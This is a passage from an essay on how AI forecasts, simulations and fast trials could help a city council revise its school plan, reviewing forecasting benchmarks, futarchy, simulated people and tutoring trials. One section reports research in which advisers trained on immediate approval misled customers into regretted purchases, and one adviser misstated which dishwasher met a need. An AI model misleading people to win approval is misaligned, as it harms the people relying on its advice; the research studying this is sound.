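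OpenAI gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model infers what she may think tomorrow, but uses the inference only to choose what to mention, and she still decides whether to send the email. This seems a sensible way to combine inference with leaving the choice to the user, since she loses only a few seconds of reading if the guess is wrong.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, takes a similar approach. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, look for the aims behind them, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. If Claude is influencing someone in a way Claude would not be comfortable disclosing, Anthropic treats that as a warning sign.

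Neither document shows how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases.

The angry email is one of the easier cases because most people have sent a message they regretted. A reminder is enough for them to imagine how they will feel in the morning. The councillors have never run schools like the ones in plan A, so an AI has to give them a fairly accurate idea of what those schools will be like before asking whether they would be glad of them.

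## Forecasts as a substitute for waiting

The councillors could get that idea by asking an AI, before they vote, to forecast what the schools will be like in three years under plan A. The AI replies that reading scores will probably rise, that there is an 80 per cent chance that at least two of the five orchestras will close, and that more nine-year-olds will dread Monday mornings. A councillor who reads this and no longer wants plan A has revised her goal in an afternoon. The forecast shortens the delay *d* in the formula *T*/*d* from years to hours, so the council could change its mind as often as it liked before signing anything.

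This works only if the AI is right about the schools and mentions whatever would have changed her mind. Researchers now know a fair amount about how accurate AI forecasts are, but nearly all the evidence comes from questions whose answers became known within months.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If two orchestras close, the AI's 80 per cent forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they all stay open, it scores 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything always scores 0.25.

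A single score means little, so researchers average over many questions. When the true chance of an event is *p*, a forecast of *f* scores (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Forecasters can reduce only the first term, which they do by giving their honest best estimate of *p*.

### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the best of them from a company called Cassi AI. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains the scores on an index where 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for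 always answering "50 per cent". Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10, so even the best forecasters are far from perfect.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the ones the AI systems get now. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair.

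The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by recruiting human professionals for every season. In summer 2026, its ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. So on short questions, AI is now roughly level with the best people.

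However, some of the AI systems' accuracy on ForecastBench comes from crowd estimates they are shown. About half the benchmark's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the crowd's current estimate before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of 527 entries did worse on these questions than they would have by copying the estimate. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that no entry had clearly done better than copying, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the crowd's estimate and 68.1 with it.

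The council has no such estimate to give its AI, because nobody is betting on its school plan. The baseline models are weaker than the best systems, so the council would probably get better forecasts than 51.5 suggests. But a system's place on the leaderboard doesn't show how well it forecasts things nobody has forecast before.

### What would happen because of the plan

The council also needs a conditional forecast, meaning one that predicts what will happen if someone takes a given action. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

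Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead the council. Suppose half of all cities have struggling schools, and 80 per cent of those cities adopt a longer school day, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Suppose also that the longer day raises the chance of good scores by ten percentage points everywhere.

| | Chance of good scores with the longer day | Without it |
|---|---|---|
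| Cities with schools in trouble | 40% | 30% |
| Other cities | 80% | 70% |
| All cities | 48% | 62% |

The cities that adopted the longer day were mostly those already in trouble, so a forecaster who knows only whether a city adopted it should say 48 per cent if it did and 62 per cent if it didn't. Both figures are correct, but a council that relied on them would reject a plan that helps every kind of city.

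Alexander describes the same flaw in questions about elections and the economy, since a party may win because the economy was already bad. One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each combination of background conditions, as in the first two rows of the table. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but an AI could forecast them all with a modest amount of computation. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. This method also corrects only for conditions that somebody thought to include.

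Researchers can test causal forecasts properly in a computer game by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and playing on. In a pilot for *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 forecast what would follow if a government became a republic, and its Brier score was much worse than when it forecast the unchanged game. Adding a condition that changed nothing made almost no difference to its score. Apparently the model did worse because it couldn't work out the effects of the change, not because the word "if" confused it. This was one small pilot with a model from 2025.

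A forecaster can also earn a good Brier score while knowing nothing about what a plan does. Suppose the school plan would raise each pupil's chance of having a job at 25 from 80 to 83 per cent. If the city adopts it, a forecaster who knows this scores 0.1411 on average, and one who thinks the plan has no effect scores 0.1420. Researchers would need to follow a few thousand pupils to tell the two forecasters apart, even though three more pupils in every hundred with jobs would matter a great deal to the city.

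### Forecasts of policies and scientific results

A test using real policies gave more hopeful results. Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, and between 2023 and 2025 it announced five changes to the scheme. One offered users 5 to 50 yuan for an approved correction. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, asked four AI models whether, after each change, measures such as the number of corrections would be above, below or close to what earlier trends implied. The questions covered the first two weeks and days 29 to 90.

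GPT-6 Astra was right on 66.7 per cent of the 40 questions, while 12 people averaged 50 per cent. The other three models ranged from 39 to 53 per cent. In a harder task, the models set up simulations of how activity would vary from day to day, and the simulated changes had almost no correlation with the real ones.

Knowing the direction might be enough for the council. But the 40 questions came from only five changes on one platform, and other events at the time may have affected the figures. All five changes also happened before GPT-6 Astra came out, so its training data may have included some information about what happened afterwards. The result justifies larger tests, but it is a weak basis for trusting a forecast about schools.

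Scientific forecasting seems to be harder. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 published results into questions for six models. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2 per cent of the time when picking which of four methods would solve a problem, but only 49.1 per cent of the time when predicting whether a particular result would appear by a given date. Always answering "no" would have been more accurate on the date questions. Its predicted dates were nine and a half months too late on average.

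In one example, GPT-5.4 had to predict whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a new type of drug strengthened morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its side effects. It predicted they would not, reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely, but they did. It answered yes to an altered version of the claim, which was false.

Most questions a research institute would ask are broader than these. A director choosing between two fields wants to know which will make more progress, and rarely needs to predict one paper's exact finding. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models. Still, the gap between its two scores is a useful warning to the council that an AI may explain convincingly how a longer day would raise scores, yet predict whether it will little better than a coin flip would.

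### Forecasts over twenty-five years

The best evidence about forecasts over decades comes from human forecasters. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other professionals how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the 25 years had passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

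On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else. They also beat a formula that was given the actual rate at which countries went nuclear over each period. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Errors on borders grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. According to a follow-up analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, if one picks at random a country that went nuclear and one that didn't, there is about a 97 per cent chance that the specialists' 25-year forecasts gave the first a higher probability.

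This is real skill over a quarter of a century, which some sceptics had thought impossible. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. They attribute the success partly to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Luck also affects a record like this, because history happens only once. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11 per cent on average, and the others put it at 18 per cent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. With the same knowledge and reasoning, they would have scored worse if one had broken out.

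Some things the council wants to know about also change slowly, such as the number of children in the city. For these, "much the same as now" is often a good forecast, but it doesn't help anyone choose between plans. Other things could change fast, such as the pupils' job prospects, which depend partly on what AI can do by the time they leave school. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters made the same kind of mistake in summer 2026, when they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year.

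### A record that takes twenty years to build

The council can't check how an AI's earlier 20-year forecasts turned out, because developers replace AI systems long before such forecasts come due. Anyone who relies on an AI's 20-year forecast is therefore assuming that skill at short-term forecasting transfers to long-term forecasting. Testing that assumption directly requires long-term forecasts that have already come due, which the council doesn't have.

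Old human forecasts partly solve this problem, but there are few good ones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked into them and found that many were too vague to score. In other cases, the statistics needed to check a forecast are missing or unreliable.

Tetlock and colleagues provide some evidence that, within a subject, skill at short-range forecasts carries over to longer-range ones. Accuracy held up better over time on nuclear weapons, where specialists already had an edge in shorter-range forecasts, than on borders, where they had none. This comparison covers only two subjects, though.

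One aim of the 2022 tournament was to find out whether people who forecast well on short-term questions can be trusted on long-term ones. It brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the results after 38 of the 172 questions had come due. Participants' accuracy on those 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various global catastrophes were by 2100. So when people disagree about the distant future, choosing those with the best short-term records won't resolve the disagreement, because they disagree too. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term forecasts, since nobody yet knows who is right about 2100.

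Even on short questions, skill at forecasting one subject doesn't fully carry over to another. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) found that GPT-5 was right on 84 per cent of questions about geopolitics and 52 per cent of those about sport. The paper used only 25 questions on each subject, and the geopolitical ones may have been easier. Still, the council would want to see a record of forecasts about schools before relying much on a record of forecasts about elections.

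Researchers could try to get around this circularity by training an AI only on text written before 2006 and asking it to forecast the results of school reforms that cities adopted that year. Within weeks, they would have a record of how well it forecasts 20 years ahead. Keeping later information out would be difficult. When Karkar and Chopra searched for news published before a certain date, later articles still turned up, including some that could give away the answer. An AI trained on so much less text would probably also be weaker than the one the council wants to use, so its record might understate how well the council's AI can forecast. Even so, a rough record would be much better than none, particularly if it covered reforms that failed as well as the famous successes.

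### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

Suppose researchers solve all this, and the council has an AI whose long-range conditional forecasts are excellent. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government that would make full use of them, called futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives define a measure of how well the country is doing. Speculators then bet on how high that measure will be if a proposed policy passes and if it doesn't. If the betting favours the policy, it becomes law. The organisers cancel the bets on the option the country didn't take.

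AI forecasters could replace the speculators, which would help because conditional betting markets have struggled to attract customers. Futarchy is appealing because a politician who wants a policy for private reasons can't justify it with a hopeful prediction. Futarchy would work well for a council that knew what it wanted.

But this council doesn't. In the earlier example, plan A was better if test results deserved more than 57 per cent of the weight, and plan B if they deserved less. Under futarchy, forecasts supply the ratings of the two plans, but the councillors have to vote on the weight before anyone places a bet. If they vote for 60 per cent, the system will choose plan A, even if they would have come to regret that weight.

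Hanson would let the representatives change the measure later. That works for policies that can change along with it. But if the council changes the weight to 40 per cent in year eight, it may already have sold the buildings, and every forecast that led to the sale may have been correct.

The council could try to avoid this by asking for forecasts of how plan A will score on whatever measure the council is using in year 20. Forecasters would then have to predict changes in the councillors' values as well as in the schools. But this method would favour plans that change what the councillors want, as would rewarding an evaluator for the council's final satisfaction.

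### Forecasting whether people will be glad

A more direct approach is to forecast whether people will regret a decision. "Will most of the councillors say in five years that they are glad they chose plan A?" has a yes-or-no answer, so researchers can score forecasts of it with the Brier score. They could start with shorter projects and ask an AI which clients will be pleased six months after the work is finished. ForecastBench is a poor guide to how well AI would do at this, because its questions are about things like share prices, armed conflicts and public events.

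There is some reason to expect forecasts to be useful. In an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues published in 2009, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. They predicted more accurately when told how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man than when shown his photograph and profile, though most of them expected the profile to be more helpful. An AI can draw on reports from people in many cities that have lengthened the school day. But a speed date is too short to change anyone's values, whereas ten years of plan A might lead the councillors to like schools they would once have hated.

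Suppose the AI tells a councillor that there is a 70 per cent chance she will regret plan A. If she trusts the forecast, she can vote against the plan, but she can't write a better instruction until she knows what was wrong with wanting higher scores. If the AI says that she will miss the orchestras and she sees at once that this is true, she has revised her goal, and it hardly matters whether the right figure was 70 per cent or 50. If she doesn't see it, she has to choose between her own view of what she wants and the AI's.

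The AI also has to think of raising the subject of the orchestras. Forecasting tournaments don't test this ability, because they supply the questions. A council that asks only about test scores can get a flawless forecast of them and still hear nothing about the orchestras. It would do better to ask what people in its position have later regretted, and to have several AI systems suggest answers before any of them estimates a probability.

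Councillors may learn more if they make some of the forecasts themselves. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable for the thinking it requires as well as for the number it produces, and that someone who gets the number from an AI misses out on that thinking. He mentions research by Tetlock and others in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to make people less politically polarised. To forecast how many orchestras will survive, a councillor must first look at the timetable, and she may realise that something in it bothers her.

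Or she may feel little until she walks into a school where nobody plays.

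## Simulated outcomes as a substitute for real ones

An AI could simulate that school for her before the vote. It could describe a Monday morning three years into plan A, or generate a video of one, so that she could react to the simulated day rather than to a figure of 80 per cent. Researchers have tried a modest version of this while training AI systems, using televisions rather than schools.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called hindsight simulation. A separate model simulates what the user decides after hearing the AI's advice and what happens next, and the rater sees that result before giving a score. In ordinary RLHF, a rater who scores advice straight after reading it has to guess how it will turn out. The AI's own words influence her guess, so it can get a higher score by raising her hopes.

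### Foresight and hindsight values

Suppose a customer needs a television with a very sharp 8K screen, and asks a shop's AI about one that might have it. Let θ stand for what she wants, *s* for the facts about the television, and *U*(*s*, θ) for how much she benefits from her decision. After the conversation she has some beliefs about the facts, *b*. The simulator has its own estimate of them, *m*, which does not depend on the conversation. In slightly simplified form:

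- foresight value = the average of *U*(*s*, θ), weighted by *b*
- hindsight value = the average of *U*(*s*, θ), weighted by *m*

Suppose *U* is 1 if she buys a suitable television at the best price, −1 if she buys an unsuitable one, and 0 if she buys nothing. The simulator gives a 20 per cent chance of an 8K screen. If the AI tells her so, she leaves the shop, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it convinces her that the chance is 90 per cent, she buys the television. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so ordinary RLHF rewards the exaggeration. The hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training with simulated hindsight discourages it.

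### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The AI could see a table of each option's features, but the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer and the rater. In all three settings, ordinary RLHF raised customers' satisfaction while the real benefit to them fell. With simulated hindsight the benefit rose, and in the shopping experiments satisfaction rose with it. One shopping experiment ended with these averages, on a scale from −1 to 1:

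| When the rater gave a score | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the AI's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The researchers also tested two of their trained models as advisers to 200 people. Each person received a requirement, such as an 8K screen, questioned one of the models, and decided whether to buy the product. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it if they regretted the purchase.

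| | Adviser trained by ordinary RLHF | Adviser trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two advisers about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is better evidence that training on early approval can teach an AI to mislead people than the 2024 experiments with faulty code were. But the models were small, the purchases were imaginary, and the outcome was a fact in a table that took seconds to reveal.

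The method also failed when one adviser trained with simulated hindsight told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had the adjustable racks she needed, although a $770 one had them too. The simulated outcome covered only the machine she bought, so a rater would have seen a satisfied customer with adjustable racks. A council that watched a simulation of plan A alone could be equally satisfied and never learn that plan B would have suited it better.

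### When the AI simulates its own advice

Liang and colleagues argue that letting an AI's own model simulate the results of its advice, as in the last row of the first table, is safe in one respect, even though the AI may seem to be grading itself. If the simulator never sees the conversation, nothing the AI tells the customer can change how well the simulated television works. The simulator's errors may be large, but the AI can't raise its score by making them larger.

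This removes the reward for raising expectations that the simulated outcome doesn't meet, but the advice can still be bad if the simulator is wrong. For example, if it put the chance of an 8K screen too high, at 60 per cent, buying the television would have a hindsight value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and training would reward the AI for selling it.

The school plan raises a further difficulty because the simulator has to read it. For the television purchase, the simulator can be given the customer's choice without the sales talk. If the plan promises that pupils will flourish, a language model may well describe flourishing pupils. The council could cut the promises and give the simulator only the actions, such as the longer timetable and the music cuts. But an AI that wrongly judges long days to be suitable for seven-year-olds would still put them in the plan and show contented children in the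 simulation, even with no incentive to deceive.

The theorem that Liang and colleagues prove is about how far ahead the rater needs to see. It assumes that the benefits at each step stay within fixed limits, that benefits count for less with each later step by a constant factor γ, and that the rater is more likely to pick an option the better it is. Under these assumptions, a simulation that stops after *N* steps misses at most γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference between two options. One step is usually enough for a television, but if each step is a year and γ is 0.9, a three-year simulation could miss up to 66 per cent of that largest difference and a ten-year one up to 31 per cent.

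### What the method leaves fixed

Hindsight simulation replaces the user's beliefs about the facts but keeps her preferences, θ, the same in both values, so it improves the check on whether the AI delivered what she wanted. In the human study, the researchers even told participants what to want. A participant could find out that her television lacked an 8K screen, but not that she would have been happier with a cheaper set and a holiday.

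A council that used the method in this form would see simulated test scores and rate the plan by them. But the simulation could include much more than scores. If it showed the councillors an ordinary school day and let them object to anything in it, they might react to something the instruction didn't mention, as they did when they visited the real schools.

A councillor might learn from such a simulated day that she would hate to run a school where nobody plays music. The simulation hardly needs to be accurate for that, and a good novel might work as well. She might also conclude that plan A would produce such a school, but that conclusion is reliable only if the simulation is accurate about the city.

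She needs both to decide how much music to give up for higher scores. If the simulated nine-year-olds are far more miserable than real ones would be, she will give the scores too little weight. The AI could also show her a different child on the same Monday, a girl from a home without books who has just finished her first novel. Both scenes might be true of plan A, and her vote could depend on which she saw first.

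Education researchers have begun to simulate pupils for purposes like this. Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Student Development Agent*, used language models to predict how pupils with different characteristics would develop in a new learning environment, including in ways that tests don't measure. The predictions matched what happened to real students, but only one case study tested this. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, warn that a model with extensive knowledge has trouble imitating a child who knows little. Its simulated nine-year-old may sound convincing but make mistakes that real children of that age wouldn't.

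### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to simulate particular people. It covers 1,052 American adults, who each filled in surveys and spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version of the study, then tried to answer further questions as each person would. Given both the interview and the surveys, it matched people's answers to a standard social survey 72.8 per cent of the time. Given only facts such as age, sex and race, it matched them 60.4 per cent of the time, about the same as always choosing the most common answer. The people themselves repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time two weeks later, so the richer simulations came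 fairly close to the practical limit.

The simulations did worse at predicting what people do. In games played for real money, the richer simulations were no more accurate than assuming everyone would make the average choice.

Others have had less success with "digital twins", which are also simulations of individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.20. By another measure, the twins were 74.8 per cent accurate, against 74.6 per cent for simulations that knew only basic demographic facts. The twins' average answer to a question was about as close to the real average as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be.

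The two studies used different questions and scoring methods. Peng and colleagues also mostly used an older model, although newer ones did little better in their tests. Park and colleagues found that their richer simulations resembled the person they modeled more than they resembled a generic simulated person, whereas the digital twins were closer to the generic one. The technique may therefore be improving, but the disagreement is a good reason to test it again on each new kind of question.

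A simulated group can also match a real group's overall answers without containing people like its members. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, took real Americans' answers to 100 survey questions and looked for the simulated person most like each of them. In their main tests, all six language models did worse than a simple program that picked each answer independently, based on how common it was. Some stronger models came close to that program or beat it. A simulated city might contain the right number of parents who want stricter discipline and the right number who want more music, but hardly any who want both. The reaction of those parents to the plan could be what would surprise the council most.

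### Realistic answers and wrong effects

The council mainly needs to know what the longer day would change. There is encouraging evidence that language models can predict such effects. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a large test in which GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the effects measured in survey experiments. The correlations with experiments in everyday settings were low. The method in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) did better on these, predicting 78 per cent of 276 results correctly, but it performed poorly on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms.

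The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. Across five experiments, the richest simulations in Park and colleagues' study ranked the effects well but exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9. If a longer school day made four more pupils in a hundred dread Mondays, a simulation with the same inflation might predict about 20 more.

Simulation builders often test whether the simulated people seem believable. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which this was the main test in 22 of 35 studies. Believability appears to be a poor guide to whether the simulated effects are right. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes. Across countries, the correlation between errors in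 the simulated answers and errors in the estimated effects was only 0.10. When they chose the prompt that made the answers most realistic, the estimated effects were less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

One cause was that the models overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Among the real people, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11. Among people simulated by a GPT model it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a theory in which beliefs lead to action. Yet that prompt, which someone choosing by how realistic the simulated people were would have rejected, gave the most accurate effects overall.

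Training models on real data from the intervention itself helps less than one might hope. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated two vaccination trials, in Ghana and Sweden. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among participants whose results were held back from the models. Four models trained on earlier trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. The researchers then trained them on a pilot, a fifth of the trial in which the payment had appeared to add only 1.6 points, and their estimates moved to between 1.6 and 2.8. The models now reproduced vaccination rates well, but they had mostly learned the pilot's result, including its error. Their forecasts for the five ways of encouraging vaccination tested in Sweden were about as accurate overall as predicting that none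 would have any effect.

These models, and the ones Li and Ji used, are well behind the best of late 2026, so newer models may make smaller errors. But the council would find it hard to tell whether they did, because it can check the simulated effect of a longer school day only against schools that have tried one. Simulated parents' opinions are easier to check, since the council can survey real parents this month.

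### The umpire's part in the story

The council could put simulated people in a simulated city instead of questioning them one at a time. AI systems would play the teachers' union, the parents and the head teachers, and another AI would decide the results of their actions. Military planners have used games like this for two centuries, with an umpire deciding the results. Stephen Downes-Martin, an expert on wargames, argues that the umpire is the "dominant player", because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the world the other players see.

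Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much an AI umpire affects the outcome of a game. He took 378 actions from nine games about the aftermath of a security breach by AI agents. The player proposing an action states its chance of success, the umpire sets a target, and a 20-sided die decides. Epstein kept every roll the same and changed only the umpire. In one case, the player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

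Running the same AI a second time reversed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it could only adjust the rulebook's ruling, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the target itself. A panel of four AI systems changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only eight, so anyone who checked only the success rate would have noticed little.

Some conclusions were much more fragile than others. One of the exercise's published findings, that a new generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings. It held in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed every time Epstein reran the same judge. A finding that rested on 190 rulings hardly changed. If the council's simulation shows the orchestras surviving, the council should ask how many of the umpire's decisions that result depended on,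 because it may have depended on a single ruling about whether a music teacher agreed to stay late.

The games had no correct answers, so nobody knows which rulings were right. Rulings made with the rulebook were the most consistent, but its rules based the target for the dice roll on the player's own estimate of the odds and added a bonus for listing more arguments in favour than against. If an AI planner played under those rules, the outcomes would reflect much of its own optimism, with some randomness from the dice.

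### What a simulation can add

Simulation is most useful when the council has the facts but nobody has worked out what they imply together. Suppose a scheduling program combines the new timetable, bus routes and hall bookings from the council's papers and shows that three of the five orchestras have no time to rehearse before the last bus. The councillors learn a fact about the plan that they had not thought to ask about, and this may change what they want from it.

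The papers contain no estimate of how unhappy the longer day would make the children. Either a person has to supply a number or a language model supplies one without stating it, and the simulated Monday morning is based on that number. It can determine which plan wins. If the councillors give test results half the weight, plan B wins when plan A rates 3 out of 10 for belonging, but plan A wins if the simulated children take the longer day a little better and the plan rates 4.5. More detailed video would not help the council choose between 3 and 4.5, but trying the longer day in a few schools for a term might.

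## Faster experiments and early indicators

After a term's trial, the councillors could visit real schools with the longer school day and see how the seven-year-olds were coping, but they still wouldn't know how those children would fare at 25. People can shorten a wait like that by running more trials at once, running each trial faster, or measuring something early that predicts the long-term outcome.

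| Method | What AI can speed up | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| More trials at once | Designing many versions and analysing the results | Finding more schools, patients or fields |
| Faster trials | Paperwork, marking and analysis | Tumours, harvests, school terms and council meetings |
| Early indicators | Finding measures in old records that predict the outcome | Building up those records, which can take a generation |

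Suppose the city has 40 primary schools and tries eight timetables, each in five schools. After a year it has learned about eight timetables instead of one, but it has had only one opportunity to revise its choice and try again, because the delay *d* is as long as before. More trials also produce more flukes. If the city tried 20 useless timetables, and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking effective by luck, the chance that at least one would look effective is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

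This method suits software better than schools, since a city can't add another 40 schools. *StudentBench* (2026) tested tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, by randomly assigning students to a human tutor, no tutor or one of several AI models. The researchers could easily add another AI tutor.

AI can shorten the work before and after a trial, but not the wait for its outcome. Suppose a one-term trial takes ten months: three to design it and get permission, four for the term itself, and three to mark tests and analyse the results. If AI cut the first and last stages to two weeks each, the trial would take five months. However fast the AI, the trial would still take at least four months, because the term lasts that long.

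### Trials of AI tutors

Education researchers have recently run some quick trials. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes one, a four-week trial of an AI science tutor in English secondary schools. Software assigned students at random, an AI marked their answers, and teachers checked the marks. The researchers treat their result as preliminary because 31 per cent of the students who took the first test never took the last one, and dropout was higher in the comparison group.

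Harrison and colleagues think speed matters because AI products change so quickly that a slow trial may produce sound results about a tutor nobody uses any more. They suggest repeating small trials as new versions appear.

Other trials reported in 2026 had the same problem. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in Sierra Leone used Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and Google replaced the model partway through. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed struggling pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Pupils had to click on their tutor, Khanmigo, to open it until the second winter, when its developer made it open automatically. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave university students a tutor based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Instructor-designed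 AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that university teachers had designed.

| Trial | Measure | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| English secondary schools | Science test | +0.33 |
| Sierra Leone | Mathematics test | +0.26 |
| Tennessee middle schools | Mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| One large US university | Final grades | −0.37 |
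| 19 universities | Exams that students sat without AI | +0.32 |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The loss of 0.37 comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses in that trial, the estimated loss was 0.29, but that estimate is less certain.

The results differ partly because people used the tutors differently. Teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around Gemini. In Tennessee, the median pupil sent Khanmigo no messages on two thirds of the days they practised, and the gains were about what the same practice website produces without AI. At the large US university, students with the tutor participated much less in online coursework, so the tutor may have replaced work that was helping them. A council using this evidence would have to judge which of these places its own schools resemble.

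All five trials measured test scores or grades, so they can't show whether higher scores were the right aim. But some of the researchers also recorded results that might make a councillor reconsider that aim. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at mathematics gained more. Google's figures imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and only 0.06 for one who started the same distance below. In the university trial, students who used the tutor were more likely to report asking their teachers fewer questions than classmates who didn't use it. A councillor troubled by either result could change her instruction after a few weeks or months, provided someone had collected the data.

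### The surrogate index

For outcomes that take decades, the council needs an early indicator, a measure that is available soon and predicts the eventual outcome. Relying on a single test is risky. In Tennessee's pre-kindergarten trial, the children who were ahead after one year fell behind in later years. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) propose combining several early measures into one prediction.

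Their method starts with old records that contain people's early measures (*S*), their backgrounds (*X*) and how they eventually fared (*Y*). The surrogate index is the average eventual outcome for people with a given set of early measures and a given background:

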